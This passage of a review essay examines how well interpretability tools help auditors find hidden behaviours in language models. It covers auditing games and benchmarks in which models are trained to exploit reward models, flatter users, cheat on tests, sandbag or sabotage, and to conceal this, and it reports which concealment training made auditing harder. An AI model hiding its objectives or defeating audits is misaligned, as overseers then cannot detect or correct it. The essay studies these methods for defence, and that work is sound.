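The result is useful evidence of how much information explanations contain, but the second classifier learned from thousands of examples labelled "affected" or "clean". The experiment is therefore itself a known-concept detection task, applied to explanations. An auditor with a single suspicious model has no such labels, and would not learn from the second classifier's output that the problem was a stripe. The two papers are compatible, since Adebayo and colleagues measured what people notice and Cardozo and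 colleagues measured what a trained classifier can extract.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic applied the design to a language model and planted something closer to a goal than a cue. Reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, make systematic mistakes. The planted objective was to exploit these mistakes by writing whatever a reward model would score highly, even if users disliked it.

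*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original researchers planted the hidden objective. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Next, they trained it to exploit most, but not all, of these biases. Finally, they trained it to hide the objective when questioned. The omitted biases test whether the model learned a general objective or just a list of habits. In the replication, the model also exploited biases that it had only read about, which is evidence of a general objective.

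Four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, reports that three of them found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams used SAEs, one of several techniques in the game, to inspect which latents were active.

The game is good evidence that people can uncover an objective nobody has named for them when SAEs are among their tools, but weaker evidence that they needed the SAEs. It used only one model, and the SAE's training data included the invented documents, so the SAE had a chance to learn latents for the biases the teams were looking for. A company auditing its own model might well have the training data too, but it could also search those documents by meaning without an SAE. A test of what the SAE adds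 should therefore compare it with that search.

The replication used a ready-made SAE that had not been trained on the documents. The researchers summed each latent's activations on a marker that opens the assistant's turn, then examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of them was active whenever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. It was also active on the documents about reward models.

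Before this training, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and sometimes to machine learning. An auditor who relied on a description written from ordinary texts might therefore have dismissed it, even though it ranked high. The researchers knew the objective when they found the latent, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not.

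### AuditBench

AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of the human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways and trained the models to conceal it in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

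One planting method used example conversations that showed the behaviour, and the other 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models were trained to conceal the behaviour either on replies that did not reveal it or with a method called KTO, which also learns from examples of what not to say. All the models performed their behaviours more often than the original Llama but rarely admitted to them.

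The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Completing raw text, on many inputs at once | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, on many inputs at once | 53.2% |
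| Continuing a reply from fixed opening words, on many inputs at once | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, one input at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

Each of the top three tools uses a second language model to write up to 100 varied inputs, runs the target model on all of them and returns the results, without reading activations. The same techniques didn't help when the agent had to write each input itself, partly because it seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

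SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The one clear success was on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, latents about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

In another case, the agent did not follow up on a good clue from the SAE. The planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. One latent's description referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

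The SAE was also at a disadvantage because it was given activations from only 50 fixed, general prompts. One of the 14 behaviours was to give Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback. If the relevant latent becomes active only when a user mentions working at Anthropic, those prompts could not have revealed the behaviour. But the choice of prompts can't fully explain the SAE's results, because activation oracles, which describe activations in words, used the same prompts and improved on chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours. A stronger agent might also make better use of the latents than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

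These results bear on the objection to detection tasks because the agent received no concept or labels and no dense probe took part, yet SAEs still added little. A test without labels is fairer to SAEs, but it introduces new competing methods, the best of which generated many replies and compared them.

### How training changes the difficulty

How a behaviour was planted affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the behaviour was planted with documents and the simpler concealment training, but in 22.2% when it was planted with conversations and KTO. On the models trained with conversations and KTO, which were the hardest, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

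The five tools that read or alter activations followed the same pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with KTO training. A benchmark with only the easiest models would have made interpretability look helpful overall.

The best tool, text completion, may also have succeeded partly because of how the behaviour was planted. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models, which had been trained on documents describing the behaviour and could reproduce similar text when the tool supplied an opening. Training data would not normally include thousands of documents describing a behaviour that arose by accident.

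Other work has found similar traces inside models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects. The method runs each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and compares their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = mean(activation after training − activation before training)

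δ often pointed to words from the training data, even though the texts have nothing to do with the subject of the training. This suggests that training affected more than the planted behaviour. Adding δ to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cakes made the model write about baking when the prompt asked for something else. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

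The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, since all the training examples share a subject. Mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes the model then learned the behaviour less well. An auditor also needs the original model to compute δ, and a finished commercial model may not have a suitable one.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools could still reveal the habit much more easily in some models than in others.

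The habit was often harder to find when the researchers added it to the data for a normal stage of the chatbot's training, or when they trained a fresh model on the replies of a model that already had it. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of tests on models trained on such replies, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make habits harder to find, so testers can't depend on it to make a test realistic. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

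Planting can also make a test too hard by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the training used to plant a habit often damages a model's general abilities. They re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, which converts activations into likely words. The lens revealed the planted habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

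Wang and colleagues recommend checking for such damage and reducing it by blending the planted model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted

With q = 0.7, the blended model keeps 70% of the change. The tester can lower q as long as the behaviour stays strong enough, which should make the planted model more like an ordinary one. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

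### How unanticipated a planted behaviour is

The auditor in these tests may be able to guess the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues published all 14 of their behaviours and allow ten guesses. An agent that had read the list could submit ten at random and be right 71% of the time (10/14), which would beat the best tool without questioning the model. The original agent wasn't given the list, but later models may have read it in training. The tools' designers had also seen some of the answers, because they adjusted the tools on 12 models that covered six of the behaviours.

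Some tests give hints deliberately. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditing agent knows that it is looking for a preference but not what the preference is for. It gets credit for "preference for owls" and none for a vague answer such as "the model seems biased". In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), hints reveal parts of the harmful behaviour to the auditing team as it works. These tests can be realistic, because real auditors often have suspicions. But the tests measure how well an auditor can narrow down a suspicion, which is easier than noticing a problem nobody has thought of.

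Even without a hint, the auditor usually knows that the model has exactly one planted behaviour. In an ordinary audit there may be no serious problem, or several, and the auditor has to decide when to stop looking.

Designers can also plant only behaviours they can imagine. Somebody had to describe each AuditBench behaviour in words to produce the training examples. The test therefore covers familiar concepts that the auditor has no reason to suspect in the model being tested, and can't cover concepts without a name. Most of the evidence that SAEs can discover unknown concepts also concerns familiar ones, so this limitation is less damaging to SAEs' defenders than it may seem.

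Testers can still make a familiar behaviour hard to guess by making it depend on an unusual condition. Most auditors would think to check for flattery, but few would check whether it depends on the user's employer. Combining 50 behaviours with 200 conditions would give 10,000 possible answers, and ten guesses would cover 0.1% of them.

### Clean controls and secret plants

An auditor who finds something suspicious in every model will always catch the planted ones. Suppose a test has ten planted models and ten clean ones. Auditors using tool A flag nine planted models and six clean ones, while those using tool B flag six planted models and one clean one. Without the clean models, tool A looks better. But if only 5 of every 100 models in real use had a problem, auditors using tool A would flag about 4.5 problem models and 57 clean ones, while those using tool B would flag 3 and 9.5. About one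 in 14 of the models flagged with tool A would have a problem, compared with about one in four with tool B.

False alarms occur in practice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built models that underperform on purpose, along with harmless decoys. In the first phase, the auditing team wrongly flagged all three decoys.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another blind game. An auditor was given three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that were not. With two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditing program, the auditor classified all five correctly. The program's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

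The saboteurs were easy to detect in one respect, because nobody had trained them to hide. The two controls were harder than usual to judge because they behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and one gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. The auditor put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each control, but would have followed up these warning signs in a real audit.

A control should go through the same kind of training as the planted model, with the behaviour left out. If the control is just the original model, an auditor may only be detecting that the planted model has had extra training. Cardozo and colleagues' result supports this concern, because a program can recognise differences between groups of models that no person would notice.

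One team should choose and plant the behaviours, and another should do the audit. A referee can hold the answer key until the auditors submit their answers. The planting team should keep some behaviours unpublished and replace them once they become known. It should also plant the same behaviour in several ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, so that a tool can't succeed just by detecting traces of one training method.

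The referee also has to confirm that each planted behaviour is present, as Adebayo and colleagues did for their artefacts. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested seven smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. They chose the models by how clearly each one showed its behaviour, using criteria fixed in advance.

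An auditor may also find a real problem that nobody planted. A test could give separate credit for this if a second team can reproduce the finding with new prompts. The clean controls would then help show whether the planting caused the problem or the original model already had it.

AuditBench itself contained a fault that Sheshadri and colleagues had not anticipated. They had a language model search 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for problems other than the planted ones, and it found one that they could reproduce. Some models did not stop at the end of a reply and went on to write the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from models with KTO training. The researchers traced it to an error in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of a reply. They corrected the data, retrained the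 affected models and repeated all the experiments. An agent that reported only this fault, and none of the 14 planted behaviours, would have failed the test.

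## Tests on behaviours nobody planted

Some AuditBench models had a fault that made them write the user's next message. Nobody had planted it, but Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed it by reproducing it. A test can be designed to work the same way, with an auditor first finding a candidate behaviour and someone then measuring it in a new experiment. The result shows whether the auditor was right, so the test doesn't need a list of answers beforehand.

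The experiment has to use new data, because anyone who reads thousands of replies will find some that look odd. Suppose an auditor notices that a chatbot mentions Paris in 6 of 30 replies to a prompt about holidays. This may be a habit or a coincidence, and the auditor could find out which from another 30 replies, but not from the 30 where they noticed the pattern.

### CHIVE and its prompt edits

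*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, introduces a pipeline of this kind called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. The pipeline collects 30 responses from the target model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour in them is. If the rating is high enough, Claude writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. The behaviour must occur in at least 30% of responses.
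3. Claude looks for the cause by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. After each edit, the pipeline collects new responses, and another language model answers the fixed question about each one.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support Claude's explanation.

One prompt asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script's randomNum(max, min) function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Claude tried several edits.

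| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Names changed to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what they do | 73% |
| Original names, without the rest of the script | 93% |

The names seem to have led Gemma to mistake the two inputs for limits. The error was just as common without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script had little effect.

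The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, and left out the rest. This gap makes chance labelling errors less likely. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after it, the standard error of the change is at most √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 13 points, so an edit with no effect would very rarely appear to shift the rate by 50. The false claims were also plausible, because each came from an edit that Claude had thought worth trying.

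The starting rates are less reliable because they come from the same 30 responses in which Claude noticed the behaviour, so some are probably a little too high. The researchers partly dealt with this by having an agent repeat each edit. About 90% of the claims held up, and the researchers dropped the rest from the main results.

### Tools that describe activations in words

The researchers used the claims to compare SAEs with activation oracles and a newer tool, natural-language autoencoders. In earlier work, all three had helped auditors identify planted behaviours.

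To ask an activation oracle about another model's activations, the user writes a question that includes a placeholder token for each activation. At each placeholder, the method adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. These included questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the tokens that produced the activations. The training therefore used labels for some concepts, but an auditor can ask the oracle about any other concept.

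An oracle's correct answer may add nothing to what an auditor can already read. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, point out that an oracle can succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. Oracles also make things up. On models trained to hide a secret word, an oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

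A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, works more like an SAE. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to write a description z of an activation h, and a second model, R, to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both learn to reduce the reconstruction error:

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

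An SAE passes the activation through a list of latents, while an NLA passes it through a few paragraphs of text. Nobody labels concepts for the NLA, although both of its models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote. Because the NLA's output is in words, an auditor doesn't have to work out what a numbered latent means.

The descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

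### No gain over reading the transcript

In the comparison, a language model predictor received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The baseline predictor had only the transcript. Each of the others also had one tool, which it could use up to five times. With the SAE or the NLA, each use covered up to 32 token positions, and the SAE returned descriptions of the 15 most active latents at each position. The predictors could read activations but not change them or the prompt, because such changes would have come close to running the experiment itself.

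The target models were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 was the main predictor, and the researchers repeated the Gemma test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives each predictor's AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
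| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools did not help on Qwen3-8B either. Letting Opus use a tool more often, or read more tokens at a time, made no significant difference. The researchers also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

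The predictors did use the tools' output. In the randomNum case, the NLA described Gemma as probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus identify the names as the problem. In another case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from an unrelated function's default settings. The NLA's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

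The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common, but most repeated what was already in the transcript. The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

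### Judging a cause and finding one

These behaviours were unanticipated in a stronger sense than planted ones, since nobody had listed them or trained a model to show them. But each claim named both the behaviour and its possible cause, so the predictor only had to judge a hypothesis that Claude had already found. In this respect, the test is more like a known-concept detection task than a discovery test.

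The way the researchers obtained the claims also favours reading the transcript. Claude thought of every candidate cause while reading responses and editing prompts, so a cause that only activations could reveal would never have entered the test. The results are good evidence that current tools don't help a strong language model choose between plausible causes, but much weaker evidence about whether the tools can suggest a cause nobody has considered.

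The CHIVE researchers doubt that suggesting causes is the hard part. They tested this on four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, which led Fraser-Taliente's team to look for faulty training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The CHIVE researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, both models gave the right cause in their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

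This usefully challenges the claim that the NLA was needed, but it covers only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Somebody had also already noticed the behaviour in each case. An auditor looking for unanticipated problems has to notice them first, and the researchers accept that the tools may help with that, for example by picking out unusual transcripts from a large collection.

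CHIVE itself may be the strongest rival here. It uses no activations, yet from 4,714 prompts it produced 1,408 investigations of Gemma for about $1.90 each, plus the cost of running Gemma. It can also find causes that are missing from a model's written reasoning. When Qwen3-8B was given a list of 14 television shows and told to choose two for a story, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which it described as a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when Claude moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

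CHIVE can miss a serious behaviour if it is rare. A behaviour that occurs in one of 100 replies to the same prompt would fail the 30% requirement. Which behaviours the pipeline labels "unexpected" also depends on instructions and examples that the researchers revised many times, until it flagged behaviours they found interesting.

The paper treats the tool comparison as a proxy for harder cases. In its reports on new models, Anthropic uses these tools to study questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Most behaviours in the comparison were simpler, and each had a cause that an edit could remove. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool would have scored, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

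Marks, a co-author, commented under the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that they thought the test was fair and had lowered their opinion of the tools because of it. Marks has more hope for the tools where experiments on the prompt are hard to run. For example, a model might avoid seriously harming someone only because it has guessed that the situation is a test. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would need a scenario realistic enough to convince the model that it could really kill somebody.

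The same difficulty makes it hard to show that the tools work in such cases. Most examples in Anthropic's reports don't include a comparison with someone who had only the transcript, so it is often unclear how much the tools added. The researchers recommend treating any causal claim based on the tools alone as merely suggestive.

### Side effects of changing a model

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., May 2026) presents a method that must produce its own hypotheses. It compares a model before and after a change, such as further training, using only the two versions' replies.

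The researchers divide a large set of prompts into groups on related subjects and give the same prompts to both versions. They then split each group in two. GPT-5 reads about 20 replies by each version from one part and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model uses the hypothesis to score replies from the other part, from 0 to 100, on how well they fit the original version. It sees one reply at a time and isn't told which version wrote it. If the hypothesis is accurate, the two versions should get different scores. All replies to a prompt stay in the same part, so the hypothesis is tested only on prompts that GPT-5 didn't see when writing it.

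A statistical test gives each hypothesis a p-value, the probability of a separation at least this large if the scores were unrelated to the version. To limit false alarms, the researchers put the p-values of M hypotheses in order, from smallest to largest, and find the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i/M

They accept the hypotheses with the smallest p-values, using a cutoff designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%. With 50 hypotheses, for example, they could accept ten if the tenth-smallest p-value was no more than 0.01.

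To check that the method could find a real difference, the researchers told one copy of a Gemini model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or a narcissist. They tried 36 personas, four times each. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis identified the persona from prompts that weren't about it. On average, though, only 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis. Many of the other hypotheses also passed the test, usually because they described something related but less specific. A hypothesis can therefore predict which version wrote a reply without identifying what changed.

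The researchers then studied three real changes to Llama models. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

| Change | Statements about values and personality (of 135) | Sentences to complete (of 50) | Questions about misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

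After edits to ten facts, a model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and turned entertainers into political figures. It was also more willing to justify deception. One edit had made it name Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the last home of the theatre director Abel Seyler, but the edits should have had little effect on anything else. A standard personality test that measures only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change.

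The zero for Harry Potter is some evidence that the differences the method reports depend on the data. But the number of accepted hypotheses also depends on which language model scores them. For the edited facts, it averaged 29.3 across the three sets of prompts with one version of Qwen and 14.0 with a version of Gemini.

Pope and colleagues did not test SAEs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues did in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They compared an SAE method, adapted from the one Jiang and colleagues used on chatbots' replies, with a language model that read models' replies directly. Both methods used two models' replies to 1,000 prompts to propose differences between the models, and a judge checked the proposals on replies to 500 other prompts. The two methods were about equally accurate.

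However, the two methods described changes differently. For a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more of the characters used to draw them. A text search confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In another comparison, only the language-model method detected that a model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected that one model had been trained to assume its users were women, because the assumption never appeared in its replies. A method that reads the model's own activations might have an advantage in such cases.

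### Labelling findings after submission

CHIVE tests causes by editing prompts, but its claims concern one prompt at a time. Pope and colleagues test their hypotheses on new prompts with the model's identity hidden, but they don't test causes. A discovery test could combine these strengths:

1. A referee chooses a model and a large set of prompts, gives half of the prompts to the auditors and keeps the rest.
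2. Each auditor uses a different method with the same budget for staff time, model fees and computing. The methods should include an SAE, an activation oracle, an NLA, retrieval from stored activations as in HARP, a CHIVE-style search and plain reading of transcripts.
3. By a deadline, each auditor submits up to 20 findings. Every finding names a behaviour and the condition that causes it, and includes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a reply.
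4. After the deadline, the referee writes new pairs of prompts that differ only in the condition, collects replies and has judges answer the question. The judges don't know which method produced the finding or which prompt met the condition.
5. The referee confirms the findings that pass, allowing for the number tested, merges duplicates and puts the rest in a common pool.

No labels for the findings exist until step 4, so no auditor can use them to choose a latent or train a probe. The referee measures each finding as

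effect = share of replies with the behaviour when the condition is present − share when it is absent

In the randomNum case, an auditor might submit the claim that the model misstates a function's range when its input names suggest limits. The referee would write 100 new functions, each in two versions, one with misleading input names and one with neutral names. If the model made the mistake in 70 of the misleading versions and 10 of the neutral ones, the effect would be 60 percentage points. An effect near zero would mean that CHIVE had found a quirk of one script.

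Before seeing the results, the judges should also rate how much each finding would matter to an auditor. Otherwise, a team could do well by submitting 20 small changes in punctuation. Merging duplicates will need care, since "more tables" and "more of the characters used to draw tables" are the same finding. The cost of training an SAE or an NLA should appear separately, because a developer can reuse the trained SAE or NLA in later audits.

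Suppose two of the auditors get these results, and together they find 15 different behaviours.

| Method | Submitted | Confirmed | Share of the pool | Missed by the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | 20 | 12 | 80% | 6 |
| SAE with descriptions | 20 | 9 | 60% | 3 |

The SAE came second, but it found three behaviours that reading transcripts had missed. A company that already reads transcripts would care most about those three. If the SAE had found nothing new, the claim that it is mainly useful for discovery would have looked weak, at least for this model and budget.

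### Behaviours that every auditor misses

The pool sets an upper limit on coverage. The transcript reader found 12 of at least 15 behaviours, so its coverage can't be above 80%, but it could be far lower. If an auditor with an activation oracle then confirmed five new behaviours, the pool would grow to 20, and the transcript reader's 12 would be 60% of it.

Ecologists can estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Their simplest formula multiplies the two catches and divides by the number of animals caught both times. Here it gives an estimate of 12 × 9 / 6 = 18 behaviours, including three that neither method found. The formula assumes that every behaviour is equally easy to find and that finding it with one method doesn't make finding it with the other more likely.

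Neither assumption is realistic. Suppose a model has 10 obvious behaviours that both methods always find, and 90 obscure ones that each method has a 10% chance of finding. Each method would find about 19 behaviours, and about 11 would be on both lists. The formula would estimate the total at about 33, but the true total is 100.

Some behaviours may be too rare to appear in the test. One that affects a single prompt in 100,000 has only about a 5% chance of being triggered in a set of 5,000 prompts. The test also can't confirm a finding that doesn't show in the model's replies, such as a suspicion that never affects what the model does. Scoring the differences a method finds can't reveal the ones it misses, as Kempf and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparison.

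The referee could plant a few behaviours in a copy of the model and measure exactly what fraction of them an auditor finds. But the training that plants a behaviour can also make it easier to find, so an auditor who found 8 of 10 planted behaviours might still have missed most of the natural ones.
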